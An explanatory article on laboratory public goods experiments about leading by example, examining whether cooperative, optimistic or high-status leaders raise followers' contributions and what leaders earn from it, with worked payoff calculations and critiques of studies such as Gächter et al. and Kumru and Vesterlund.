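# Which personal traits and status make leaders effective in cooperation experiments

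## How do experiments measure whether a leader is effective?

Leading by example means publicly doing first what one hopes others will do. For example, a donor might announce a large gift before a charity approaches anyone else, or a company might adopt a costly safety practice before its competitors do. Economists study this with the public goods game, a laboratory exercise in which participants divide real money between themselves and a shared project. One participant, the leader, decides first, and the others, the followers, see the leader's contribution before choosing their own. The leader cannot give orders or punish anyone who refuses to contribute, so any influence comes from the example and sometimes from what the followers know about the leader.

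Some researchers have used the game to test whether cooperative or optimistic people make better leaders, and others have used it to test whether high-status people do. The group's total is not enough to measure how effective a leader is, because a leader can raise it in two different ways.

### The game

Each of n players receives e tokens and decides how many of them, c_i, to put into a common pool. Player i then earns

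payoff = e − c_i + m × (sum of all contributions)

The return per token, m, is the amount each group member, including the contributor, receives from one contributed token when a kept token is worth 1. Cartwright and Lovett (2013), in *Leadership and conditional cooperation in public good games*, ran the game with groups of four, 20 tokens each and, in one version, m = 0.4. A player who contributes a token in that version gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, but the group receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in total. Each player ends with 20 if everyone keeps everything and 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone contributes everything. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Self-interest and group interest conflict in this way whenever m is below 1 and n × m is above 1, where n is the group size.

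In an ordinary public goods game, all players decide at the same time. *On the effectiveness of leading by example in public goods games* (Sohn and Jang, 2024) describes the version in which one player goes first as a two-stage game with the same payoffs. Because the change of order adds no reward or threat, a researcher can attribute any difference in contributions to the followers having seen the leader's choice, or to the leader knowing that they would see it.

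If all players cared only about money, and all of them knew it, the order of play would change nothing. Followers would keep their tokens whatever the leader did, and the leader would foresee this and keep hers. Leadership by example can work only if some followers respond to what the leader does.

### Conditional cooperation and how to measure it

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Non-cooperators, called free-riders in most of the literature, contribute nothing as followers whatever the leader does. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications of the experiment that introduced the standard way of telling these types apart, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free-riding was also frequent.

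The standard approach is a form of the strategy method. Each participant fills in a table beforehand, stating how much they would contribute in reply to every amount the leader might give. With 20 tokens, the table has 21 rows, from 0 to 20. Participants also decide how much they would contribute as leader, without knowing anyone else's choice. Researchers can then see how each person would reply even to contributions that leaders seldom make, and compare how the same person behaves as leader and as follower.

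In Cartwright and Lovett's leader-follower game at m = 0.4, 63% of participants were conditional cooperators and 15% were non-cooperators. On average, the conditional cooperators contributed only about 0.63 of a token more for each extra token the leader contributed.

The other common method is to let groups play for many rounds and relate what followers give to what the leader gave. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's meta-analysis *Leading-by-example* did this with the individual decisions from 14 experiments and 248 groups with leaders. It estimated that each follower contributes about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the leader contributes. This probably overstates the leader's influence, because the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds and a leader may well give more after a round in which followers were generous. A reply table avoids this problem because the participant fills it in without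 knowing anything about the particular leader.

*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), another meta-analysis, reports a similar-looking figure, that followers contribute on average about 79% of what the leader contributes. This ratio compares contribution levels, so it can be high even when the leader has no influence. If followers would have given 8 tokens anyway and the leader gives 10, the ratio is 80% although the leader has not affected them. Influence is measured by the slope, which is how much more followers contribute, in total, for each extra token from the leader. This is the follower response, r.

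### When leading pays

We can use r to work out whether a leader who cares only about her own earnings would gain by contributing one more token to set an example.

- She gives up the token, which costs her 1.
- She receives m back from her own contribution.
- The followers add r tokens between them, and each of those also pays her m.

Her net gain is −1 + m + m × r. This is positive when

r > (1 − m) / m

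At m = 0.75 the followers together must add more than a third of a token. At m = 2/3 they must add more than half a token, and at m = 0.5 more than one token. Because this is the total across all followers, a larger group meets the condition more easily if each follower's response stays the same.

| Return per token (m) | Total response needed (r above) | Needed from each of three followers |
|---|---|---|
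| 0.2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

In experiments that allow only a yes-or-no choice, r is the increase in the follower's probability of giving when the leader gives. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, paired a leader with one follower at m = 0.75. Each could take a dollar or give both players 75 cents. Giving cost the leader 25 cents, and she received 75 cents if the follower gave. She therefore earned more on average by giving if it raised the follower's chance of giving by more than 33 percentage points.

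Cartwright and Lovett applied the condition to their participants' actual reply tables to calculate which leader contribution would have earned the most money. It was zero at m = 0.2, zero at m = 0.4 and the full 20 tokens at m = 0.8. The table above explains why. At m = 0.2, even three followers who matched the leader token for token would add only 3 tokens for each token the leader gave, and the leader needs more than 4. At m = 0.4, a rough calculation from the share of conditional cooperators and their average reply gives a total response of about 1.2, short of the 1.5 needed. This calculation ignores the quarter or so of participants who fitted neither type. At m = 0.8, the same calculation gives about 1.1, more than four times what the leader needs.

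Real leaders do not see the reply tables before they choose, so they act on a belief about r, which depends on how optimistic they are. In Cartwright and Lovett's model, the leader thinks that each follower will match her with probability p and otherwise give nothing, so the response she expects is p times the number of followers. With three followers and m = 0.4, a leader who cares only about money should contribute everything if she thinks p is above one half, and nothing if she thinks it is below.

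Their model also allows for a leader who dislikes ending up poorer than her followers. She needs better odds to contribute, because every follower who fails to match her ends up richer than she does. If that dislike has a weight of 0.5 (the model lets it range from 0 to 1), p must exceed about 0.65. The model implies that a person with a strong sense of fairness may contribute readily as a follower but hold back as a leader, while a purely selfish person with optimistic beliefs does the reverse. Experiments on cooperative leaders provide direct evidence on whether people behave this way.

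### Giving more, or drawing more from the same gift

Suppose two leaders each lead a group of four in which every member has 20 tokens, m = 0.4, and followers give nothing when the leader gives nothing. The first leader contributes 15 tokens and her followers' response is 1, so they add 15 in total. The second contributes 10 and her followers' response is 2, so they add 20. Both pools contain 30 tokens, so someone who looked only at the total would call the leaders equally effective.

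They reached the same result in different ways, which affects what the leaders themselves earn. The first leader earns 5 + 12 = 17, which is 3 less than if nobody had contributed, while the second earns 10 + 12 = 22, which is 2 more. The first leader is generous, while the second is influential, in the sense that each token she contributes has a larger effect on what others contribute.

Even the second leader earns less than her followers, who average about 25. Leaders usually earn less than followers, a pattern called the leader's curse, because they contribute more and everyone draws the same return from the pool. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, leaders contributed 60% of their tokens and followers 48%. This doesn't mean that leaders would earn more by giving nothing. Eichenseer also found that they are usually no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader.

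Leaders can give more without much change in how followers respond to each token they give. When Cartwright and Lovett raised m from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, the average leader contribution rose from 3.9 to 6.3 to 8.5 tokens. Conditional cooperators responded mostly to the leader's contribution rather than to m, giving 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70 of a token for each token from the leader.

In most of these experiments the leader is anonymous, and followers see only how much the leader contributes. If a kind person and a calculating one both give 10 tokens, followers have identical information and cannot treat the two differently. A trait such as cooperativeness or optimism can therefore affect the group only by changing how much the leader gives. When the game is repeated, followers can also notice whether the leader is steady or gives up after a disappointment, but they still see only the leader's contributions.

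A leader's visible status can raise contributions in two ways. Followers who know that the leader ranks above them may copy a gift of 10 tokens that they would have ignored from someone else, which is a change in r. The leader may also give more, either because her rank makes her feel generous or because she expects people to follow her. Higher contributions under high-status leaders could come from either or both of these effects, so to isolate the followers' response, a researcher has to compare followers who faced the same gift from leaders of different rank. This comparison is simple in Kumru and Vesterlund's yes-or-no game because there are only two possible gifts.

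### Where the status comes from

Researchers can compare leaders of high and low status by recruiting people who already differ in rank or by creating the difference in the laboratory. Tutić and Grehl (2018) note that earlier public goods experiments used both general markers of status, such as gender and scholastic experience, and narrower ones, such as performance in a general knowledge quiz.

Kumru and Vesterlund created status in their experiment instead of using naturally occurring markers, for reasons that also apply to other studies. Participants have to agree on who ranks higher, but they may not agree when each person has several markers and people differ over how athletes compare with studious types. A more serious problem is that a marker of status may also be a marker of different preferences. They give the example of an experiment that treats men as high-status and women as low-status.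 Some studies have found men more trusting and women more inclined to reciprocate. If so, male leaders would give more and female followers would copy more, as a theory of status predicts, even if status had no influence on anyone.

Experimenters can induce status in the lab to separate it from the traits that usually accompany it. Kumru and Vesterlund gave participants a trivia quiz and then held an award ceremony for a "star" group, with applause and ribbons. In half the sessions, the participants with the largest numerical answers to the last question became stars, and in the other half those with the smallest did, so the stars were unlikely to be cleverer or kinder than the rest. But a ribbon earned twenty minutes earlier is a weak substitute for a reputation built over years, and Kumru and Vesterlund call the difference they induced relatively small. Naturally occurring status is as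 strong as it is in life, but it comes with wealth, education, acquaintance and whatever else helped produce it, which makes its own effect hard to isolate.

### The average effect of having a leader

Leading by example raises contributions in many experiments but has little effect in others. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found average contributions of 38% of the endowment in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one, and they estimated the effect at 11 to 13 percentage points in regressions. But Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, list five studies with positive effects and six with weak or non-significant ones, and they found only a small effect in their own experiment. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than example did. Yu and Kocher add that followers' contributions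 rise and fall with the leader's in almost all the studies, including those where having a leader did not raise average contributions. A leader who gives little can lower a group's contributions about as readily as a generous one can raise them, so the benefit of having a leader depends a good deal on who leads.

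## Do cooperative and optimistic people lead better?

Theory gives some reason to doubt it. Cartwright and Lovett's model implies that fair-minded people may hold back as leaders, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin set out a related model alongside their meta-analysis. In their version, people contribute as followers because they feel bad about being better off than someone who has already given. When conditional cooperators are going to copy whatever the leader does, that feeling has no bearing on the leader's own choice, and she should go by how many people she expects to copy her. Two leaders with the same expectations should then give the same amount, however differently they would behave as followers. (The model assumes that everyone dislikes falling behind to the same degree.)

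In experiments, people who cooperate as followers give much more as leaders. They also expect more cooperation from others, so they might give more because they are cooperative or because they are optimistic. The reason could matter in practice, because an optimist may stop giving once she learns that followers cooperate less than she expected, while someone who gives because she cares about the group may continue.

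### Cooperative followers as leaders

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2012) ran the main experiment on this question, reported in *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, with 102 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played once, in pairs of one leader and one follower, with 5 tokens each. A kept token paid its owner £1.50, and a contributed token paid each player £1, or two-thirds of its kept value. Each player earned £7.50 if both kept everything and £10 if both contributed everything. If the leader contributed all 5 tokens and the follower contributed none, the leader earned £5 and the follower earned £12.50.

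Every participant made decisions as both leader and follower, filling in a table of replies for the follower role. Participants also predicted how followers would reply, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

The reply table measured cooperativeness. Each token a follower contributes costs her 50 pence, and because she moves last in a game played only once, it cannot bring her anything later. Her replies therefore reflect how she wants to treat the leader. A leader's contribution is harder to interpret, because it could be generosity or an attempt to get the follower to contribute.

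On this measure, 46% of the students were non-cooperators. The researchers divided the conditional cooperators by the strength of their replies into weak cooperators (22% of the students) and strong cooperators (26%). The remaining students, about 6%, fitted none of these types.

As leaders, non-cooperators contributed an average of 12% of their tokens (about 0.6 tokens), while strong cooperators contributed 57% (about 2.85). The non-cooperators probably contributed as an investment, since they gave nothing when they had nothing to gain.

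Gächter and colleagues found that cooperative people were clearly the better leaders, as measured by the group's total contribution. They combined the leaders' contributions with the participants' reply tables to calculate how much a pair could expect to contribute under each type of leader. Out of a possible 10 tokens, the expected total was 0.92 with a non-cooperator in the lead, 2.87 with a weak cooperator and 3.89 with a strong cooperator.

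### What cooperative leaders earned

We can convert these totals into money. A pair starts with tokens worth £15, and each contributed token adds 50 pence to the pair's earnings because it pays out £2 instead of £1.50. A leader earns £7.50, minus £1.50 for each token she contributes, plus £1 for each token in the pool. A strong cooperator contributes 2.85 tokens to a pool of 3.89, so she earns 7.50 − 1.50 × 2.85 + 3.89, or about £7.12.

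| Leader | Leader contributes | Expected total | Leader earns | Follower earns | Pair earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperator | 0.6 tokens | 0.92 tokens | £7.48 | £7.98 | £15.46 |
| Strong cooperator | 2.85 tokens | 3.89 tokens | £7.12 | £9.83 | £16.95 |

(Because of rounding, anyone who recalculates the non-cooperator's earnings from 0.6 tokens will get a few pence more.)

The pair gained about £1.49 from having a strong cooperator as leader, with the follower gaining £1.85 and the leader losing 36 pence. Both types of leader earned slightly less than the £7.50 they would have had if neither player had contributed.

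The reason is that followers responded weakly. Pairs led by a strong cooperator contributed about 2.97 tokens more than pairs led by a non-cooperator. The leader supplied 2.24 of those tokens, about three-quarters, and the follower only about 0.73, so each extra token from the leader brought roughly a third of a token from the follower. At this return per token, the leader comes out ahead only if the follower adds more than half a token for each extra token she contributes.

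The other quarter came from followers responding to a larger gift. The leaders were anonymous, so followers would have responded the same way to the same gift from anyone. The experiment shows that cooperative people give more when they lead, but not whether followers respond more to a gift when they know a cooperative person made it.

The researchers also did not assign cooperativeness at random, which would hardly be possible. Strong cooperators may differ from non-cooperators in upbringing, income or how well they understood the game, and any of these could affect how much they give as leaders. Gächter and colleagues looked at several such characteristics. Economics students gave less as leaders, as did people with high scores for Machiavellianism, a personality measure of readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Giving more to encourage others to contribute lost leaders money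 in this game, so manipulative people had no financial reason to do it. Gender and attitude to risk had no clear effect.

People may also want to be consistent. Someone who has just filled in a generous reply table may feel obliged to be generous as a leader too. If so, an experiment in which everyone plays both roles within an hour would overstate how far cooperativeness carries over from one role to the other.

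### Optimism and the false consensus effect

Strong cooperators were far too optimistic about followers. Almost 80% of them expected their partner to be a strong cooperator, but only 26% of the participants were. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency to think that others are more like oneself than they are.

If strong cooperators believed their own predictions, they had a selfish reason to give. A leader whose follower matches her token for token gains 50 pence on every token she contributes, so she earns most by contributing all five. A strong cooperator who gave 2.85 tokens and got 2.85 back would have earned about £8.93, against the £7.12 she could expect. Cooperative leaders may therefore be no more generous than anyone else and merely misjudge their followers. But strong cooperators gave little more than half of the five tokens that would have earned them the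 most if they were certain of being matched, so they either doubted their predictions or had a motive other than money.

The false consensus effect is not necessarily an error in reasoning. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, an earlier version of a paper discussed below, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) prefer the term "consensus effect" because a rational person can hold such beliefs. A person's own behaviour is evidence about people in general. Suppose someone thinks every share of cooperators from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and then observes only her own choice. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should estimate the share at two-thirds if she cooperates and one-third if she does not. Blanco and colleagues also cite an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel in which participants showed a clear consensus effect but gave their own choice no more weight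 than it deserved as evidence.

By this standard, the 80% figure doesn't prove irrationality. Someone who has to predict one stranger's replies with only her own as evidence may sensibly predict similar ones. Still, the strong cooperators were wrong most of the time, and their optimism lowered their own earnings while raising their followers'.

To separate optimism from cooperativeness, Gächter and colleagues used each participant's predictions to measure her optimism. They then used regression to estimate how much strong cooperators and non-cooperators would differ as leaders if they had the same expectations of followers. The gap was 2.24 tokens without this adjustment and 1.71 with it, so differences in optimism explain about a quarter of the gap. The remaining gap goes against Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, in which leaders with equal expectations behave alike.

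The estimate of a quarter could be too low or too high. Stated predictions are a noisy measure of what people expect, and controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the influence of beliefs, so beliefs may matter more than estimated. But a prediction may also reflect how cooperative a person is. Two people in the same category can differ in how strongly they feel about cooperating, and if the one who feels more strongly also makes the more optimistic prediction, the regression attributes some of the effect of her cooperativeness to her optimism.

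The comparison between cooperative people who were optimistic and those who weren't also rests on very few cases. About 27 participants were strong cooperators, and if almost 80% of them expected a partner of their own kind, only about six did not. A better test would be to tell all the leaders how followers really behave and see whether the cooperative ones still give more.

### When leaders know the odds

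Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014) did this with 160 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, in *Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma*. Their game was simpler than the one in Nottingham. If the leader defected, the game ended and both players received 10 units of money. If she cooperated, the follower could cooperate too, which gave both players 14, or defect, which gave the leader 7 and the follower 17. A leader who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk should cooperate if she thinks the chance that the follower will cooperate is above 3/7, or about 43%.

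Participants played the game once, in sessions of ten, choosing first as followers and then as leaders. The researchers varied what happened between the two choices. One group made the second choice immediately after the first. A second group guessed how many of the other nine participants had cooperated as followers, and could earn money for accuracy. A third group learned the true number.

| Between the two choices | Participants | Cooperated as follower | Cooperated as leader | Cooperative followers who also led by cooperating | Other participants who led by cooperating |
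|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 55% | 28% | 10 of 22 | 1 of 18 |
| Guessed how many others cooperated | 60 | 53% | 55% | 27 of 32 | 6 of 28 |
| Learned how many others cooperated | 60 | 55% | 57% | 23 of 33 | 11 of 27 |

In all three groups, people who cooperated as followers were more likely to cooperate as leaders. Blanco and two of her co-authors had found this pattern in an earlier experiment of the same kind, and Altmann, Dohmen and Wibral had found it in a trust game, where the first player decides how much money to send to the second.

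The finding fits poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's theory of fairness, on which Cartwright and Lovett's model is based. In that theory, a person loses α units of satisfaction for every unit of money by which the other player is ahead of her, and β for every unit by which she is ahead. The theory assumes that α is at least as large as β, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

- As a follower, she gets 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so she cooperates if β is above 0.3.
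- As a leader who expects the follower to cooperate with probability b, she gets 14b + (7 − 10α)(1 − b) from cooperating and 10 from defecting. She cooperates if b is above (3 + 10α) / (7 + 10α).

Anyone fair-minded enough to cooperate as a follower has a β above 0.3 and hence an α above 0.3, so she should cooperate as a leader only if the expected share of cooperative followers (b) is above 60%. For a selfish leader, the threshold is only 43%. When the expected share is between 43% and 60%, selfish people should therefore cooperate as leaders and fair-minded people should not. The actual share across the whole experiment was 54%, but fair-minded people cooperated as leaders more often than the rest.

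The theory could still hold if cooperative people were optimistic enough to clear their higher threshold, and the second group gave some support to this. Participants who cooperated as leaders had guessed on average that 6.2 of the nine others were cooperators, while those who defected had guessed 2.7. People's guesses closely followed their own choices as followers, and they acted on those guesses as leaders. All 17 who expected three or fewer cooperators defected, and all 13 who expected seven or more cooperated. Only 10 of the 60 passed up a choice that was profitable given their guess, and six of those had guessed four cooperators, where the expected gain was about 1%. Once the researchers controlled for the guess, a participant's choice as a follower barely helped predict her choice as a leader.

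Taken alone, this would mean that cooperative people lead only because they are optimistic, but Blanco and colleagues point out that the guesses may again have partly reflected how much people wanted to cooperate. A guess between 0 and 9 can vary with how strongly somebody favours an option, which a choice between two options cannot show.

The third group did not have this problem, since everyone in a session had nearly the same information. With the announced number held constant, people who had cooperated as followers were still about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as leaders. This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), but it met that standard in two alternative versions of the analysis. The researchers also describe the difference as three to seven percentage points, which does not fit their own regression. The coefficients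 that Blanco and colleagues published in 2009 for the same data imply a difference of 11 to 26 points, depending on the number of cooperators in the session.

Seven people cooperated as leaders even though they knew so few others had cooperated that they should expect to lose money. Five of the seven had also cooperated as followers.

Participants may not have fully believed or absorbed the number, in which case some of the remaining difference would still reflect differences in beliefs. The pilot sessions make this a serious worry, because the same written information had no significant effect on leaders there. They began to use it only after the experimenters explained aloud, with examples, that one of the nine choices would be their own partner's. Even then, leaders responded to an announced number less than half as strongly as the second group had responded to their own guesses. Blanco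 and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but note that other research on the consensus effect has found no sign that people underuse information that contradicts their expectations.

### How much of it is optimism?

Blanco and colleagues conclude that cooperative people lead by cooperating mainly because of what they expect from others, and only partly because of what they want. Gächter and colleagues conclude that what people want matters more, with expectations accounting for about a quarter of the effect.

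The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the estimated effect of correcting people's beliefs depends on the comparison group. Among participants who made guesses, 84% of the cooperative followers cooperated as leaders, compared with 21% of the others, a gap of 63 points. Among those who learned the true number, the gap was 29 points, less than half as large. But making a guess seems to have strengthened the link between how people behaved as followers and as leaders, perhaps because they had just put their optimism or pessimism into a number. Among participants who neither guessed nor learned the true number, the gap was 40 points, and compared with that group, correct information reduced the gap by only about a quarter. Each group had 40 to 60 people, so all of these figures are uncertain by ten points or more.

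The games differed as well. At Royal Holloway, leaders could expect to gain by cooperating if more than 43% of followers cooperated, and 54% did. Anyone with a fairly accurate view of others therefore had a selfish reason to lead, so the decision to lead depended a good deal on what people expected of followers. In Nottingham, leaders needed half a token back, but followers returned a third. Someone with accurate beliefs who cared only about their own earnings would have contributed nothing, which leaves more of the giving to be explained by other motives. If this is right, optimism should matter most when leading is close to profitable, and cooperativeness should matter most when leading clearly loses money. None of the studies discussed here tested this within a single experiment.

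The other motives are less clear. One may be concern for the players' combined earnings and for whoever earns less. In the Royal Holloway game, a leader who cooperates raises combined earnings from 20 to 24 even if the follower then defects, and to 28 if he cooperates. A follower who cooperates raises the total from 24 to 28 and the lower income from 7 to 14. Someone who cares about both therefore has a reason to cooperate in either role. Concern for the total alone would not explain the behaviour, because it would also lead followers to cooperate after the leader had defected. In three earlier experiments that Blanco and colleagues cite, about 95% of followers defected in that situation. Another possible motive is altruism that grows towards people who have shown themselves to be kind. The data do not distinguish between the two.

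Leading also seems to require a willingness to risk betrayal, which following does not. Bohnet and colleagues, whose work the same paper reviews, asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be before they would trust a stranger. People demanded better odds when the stranger would decide whether to repay them than when a random device would. Apparently people mind being let down by a person more than bad luck. In survey data from Naef, Fehr and others, people with a strong aversion to betrayal trusted less in a trust game, although their expectations of others were no lower. A follower never runs this risk because she already knows what the leader has done. This may be why 12 of the 22 cooperative followers in the first Royal Holloway group defected when it was their turn to lead.

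Optimism is also easier to change than a person's character. In the group that guessed what others would do before switching roles, 55% cooperated as leaders, compared with 28% in the group that switched without guessing, although the share of cooperative followers was practically the same. The guessers had received no new information. They had only thought about what the others were likely to do, and in this game an accurate guess favoured cooperating as a leader.

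### From the leader's gift to the followers' expectations

In groups with more than one follower, each follower can see what the leader gave but has to guess what the other followers will do. A conditional cooperator's contribution depends on that guess, so a generous leader could raise contributions by making followers more optimistic about one another.

Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas*, examined this in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. An earlier version, Gächter and Renner (2014), *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, gives the fullest account of the numbers. They recruited 96 students at the University of Erfurt and formed 12 groups with a leader and 12 without. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and the return per token was 0.4. Leaders were chosen at random, so a wish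 to lead or any other trait could not influence the comparison. In every round, followers saw the leader's contribution, estimated the average contribution of the other two followers, and then made their own contributions. They were paid for accurate estimates.

In the first round, followers knew only what the leader had contributed. The more the leader gave, the more they expected one another to give, and they contributed close to what they expected. In later rounds, they also knew what the other followers had given in the previous round, and this influenced their expectations more than the leader's current contribution did. One more token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of the others' contributions by 0.37 of a token, while one more token in the other followers' previous average raised it by 0.52.

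People contributed roughly what they expected the others to contribute. Followers gave about 0.92 of a token for each token they expected from the others, and members of groups without a leader gave about 0.89. At any given level of expectation, people gave practically the same amount with and without a leader. So an anonymous leader doesn't seem to make people more willing to cooperate, but she does change what they expect the rest of the group to do.

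Leaders in this experiment did not raise contributions overall. Groups with a leader averaged 9.64 tokens and groups without one 10.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leaders on average, and somewhat less than they expected other followers to give. Leaders gave about as much as they expected from followers, or a little more, and cut back when followers fell short. Gächter and Renner conclude that good leaders need to be thick-skinned and accept some exploitation.

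Their estimates can be used to calculate roughly whether persistence benefits a leader. With three followers and a return of 0.4, a leader gains from adding a token only if the followers together add more than 1.5. One extra token from her raises each follower's expectation by 0.37, so the three together contribute about 1.0 more in the same round, and she loses. In the next round, the followers have seen each other give more, and their expectations rise again. If she keeps her contribution one token higher, their total response grows to about 1.6 tokens in the second round and 1.9 in the third. She would roughly break even over three rounds and gain after that. This calculation takes the regression estimates at face value and assumes that the leader affects followers only through their expectations, so the exact timing is unreliable. Still, the estimates suggest that a leader who gives up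 after one disappointing round does so just before her followers' expectations would have risen enough to make up for her extra contribution.

Gächter and Renner did not measure how cooperative their leaders were, but their results suggest that a cooperative leader would be most useful at the very start, when followers have no record of one another's behavior to weigh against her example. They also suggest that optimism alone may not be enough to keep a leader contributing in a group that lasts. The strong cooperators in Nottingham chose without seeing their partners' replies, so they could remain optimistic. A leader who plays ten rounds learns after the first that followers give less than she does, and if she gave only because she was optimistic, she then has a reason to stop. However, in the data that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, which include this experiment, leaders' contributions fell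 no more than followers' did, and groups with a leader kept their advantage over time.

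## Do people follow high-status leaders more in the laboratory?

Two experiments, one with pairs and one with groups of four, have tested whether followers respond more strongly to a leader they know to have high status. In both, followers copied high-status leaders more readily than low-status ones. In the pairs, total contributions were much higher under high-status leaders, but in the groups of four they were about the same under both kinds of leader.

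### Pairs of stars and non-stars

Kumru and Vesterlund recruited 96 participants in Pittsburgh for eight sessions of 12. The trivia quiz and award ceremony put six people in each session into the star group. The stars received ribbons and shiny black folders with a gold star, then sat in the front two rows, where the walls had large gold stars on them. The other six received yellow manila folders and sat at the back.

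The game lasted 12 rounds. In every round, the computer paired each star with a non-star. The same two people never played together twice in a row or more than twice in total. Participants knew that their partner belonged to the other group, but not who their partner was. The stars led in four sessions and the non-stars in the other four. In each round, a player could keep a dollar or give both players 75 cents.

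Participants cared about the stars. They seemed anxious to learn which group they were in, and several stars asked whether they could keep their ribbons. But in a survey at the end, only one person mentioned the stars when explaining his or her choices in the game.

| Rounds | Leader's status | Leaders who contributed | Followers who contributed after the leader did | Followers who contributed after the leader refused | All followers who contributed |
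|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | High | 55% | 45% | 6% | 27% |
| All 12 | Low | 33% | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| First six | High | 64% | 52% | 6% | 35% |
| First six | Low | 44% | 34% | 9% | 19% |
| Last six | High | 46% | 37% | 6% | 19% |
| Last six | Low | 23% | 26% | 2% | 7% |

(In one session, no low-status leader contributed in the last six rounds, so the 26% is an average over the other three sessions.)

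Each pair could make at most two contributions per round. Pairs averaged 0.83 contributions when the star, the high-status player, moved first and 0.46 when the non-star did, so contributions were about 80% higher when the star led. Contributions fell over time under both kinds of leader, as they usually do in public goods games, but the difference hardly changed.

Earnings rose much less than contributions. A pair that contributes nothing still earns $2 a round, and each contribution adds only 50 cents, so pairs led by a star earned about 8% more. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, cite the experiment as evidence about prestige, the rank people freely grant to someone whose skill or success they admire. They write that the pairs earned 80% more money, but 80% was the increase in contributions.

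### How much came from a stronger response?

High-status leaders contributed more often, and followers were also more likely to match them when they did. Both changes raised followers' contributions, from 13% to 27%. The table makes it possible to estimate how much each one mattered, because the share of followers who contribute is

(share of leaders who contribute × followers' rate after a contribution) + (share of leaders who refuse × followers' rate after a refusal)

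- With low-status leaders, this is 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 5%, or about 13%.
- If leaders had contributed as often as the stars did but followers had replied as they did to non-stars, it would be 0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 5%, or about 19%.
- With high-status leaders, it is 0.55 × 45% + 0.45 × 6%, or about 27%.

Counted this way, more giving by leaders explains between five and six points of the increase, and followers' stronger response explains the other eight or nine. This split depends on which change is counted first. If followers' replies change first, while leaders still contribute only 33% of the time, the result is also about 19%. Each change alone would therefore add between five and six points. The remaining three points appear only when both happen, because followers' stronger response makes a bigger difference when leaders contribute more often.

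Leaders made most of the extra contributions. When the star led, every 100 pairings produced about 37 more contributions, 22 of them from leaders. Only six to nine of the 37 came directly from followers being more willing to match the same gift.

The indirect effect of status may have been larger. Kumru and Vesterlund think that high-status leaders contributed more because they expected followers to copy them. The contribution rates of high- and low-status leaders differed by 20 points in the first six rounds and by 23 in the last six, which suggests that their expectations differed early on and stayed different. But the researchers did not ask leaders what they expected, so this explanation is inferred from their behaviour.

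As followers, stars matched only 30% of contributions, about the usual rate in a similar experiment without stars, which suggests that winning a star did not simply make people feel generous. A sense of entitlement would have made them less generous. In a bargaining experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Kumru and Vesterlund cite, people who had earned their role tended to make less generous offers.

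### Who gained from leading

A leader in this game gains from contributing if it raises the follower's chance of contributing by more than 33 percentage points. The follower's chance rose from 6% to 45% (39 points) when a high-status leader contributed, and from 5% to 30% (25 points) when a low-status leader did. On average, contributing therefore earned a high-status leader about 4 cents and cost a low-status leader about 6 cents.

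Stars gained from contributing only in the early rounds. In the first six rounds, a star's contribution raised the follower's chance of contributing by 46 percentage points and earned the star about 9 cents. In the last six, the increase fell to 31 points, and the star lost about 2 cents by contributing. Stars still contributed 46% of the time in those later rounds, so they either were slow to notice the change or had other reasons to give.

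Even over the whole game, stars earned less by going first. They earned $12.80 over the 12 rounds as leaders and $14.60 as followers of non-stars. Non-stars earned $12.20 as leaders and $16.10 as followers. Kumru and Vesterlund conclude that a high-status person would not necessarily volunteer to go first, but add that this might change if a leader had several followers, since one contribution could then prompt several others.

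### How certain is the stronger response?

People in the same session play together repeatedly and influence one another, so their choices are not independent. Kumru and Vesterlund therefore treated each session as a single observation and compared four sessions with four others. There are 70 ways to divide eight sessions into two sets of four, so the lowest p-value a one-sided test of this kind can normally give is 1/70, or about 0.014.

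The test of total contributions reached that limit, because every session with stars in the lead had higher contributions than every session with non-stars in the lead. The separate tests of leaders' and followers' contributions also gave p = 0.014. For the rate at which followers matched a contributing leader, however, p was 0.079, and a two-sided test would give about twice that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of play affects contributions, but weaker evidence that followers respond differently to the same contribution when a star makes it.

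The conclusion that leading was profitable only for stars is even less certain. It requires the true response to be above 33 points for stars and below 33 for non-stars. Even if all the choices had been independent, each estimate would have a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points, so either true response could be on the other side of 33.

The design also doesn't separate the effect of the leader's status from that of the follower's. Every pair consisted of a star and a non-star, so high-status leaders always had low-status followers. Those followers may have been drawn to the leader's status, or they may have felt less sure of themselves after watching half the room receive ribbons and being sent to the back, and so copied whoever went first. The experiment had no pairs of two stars or two non-stars, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

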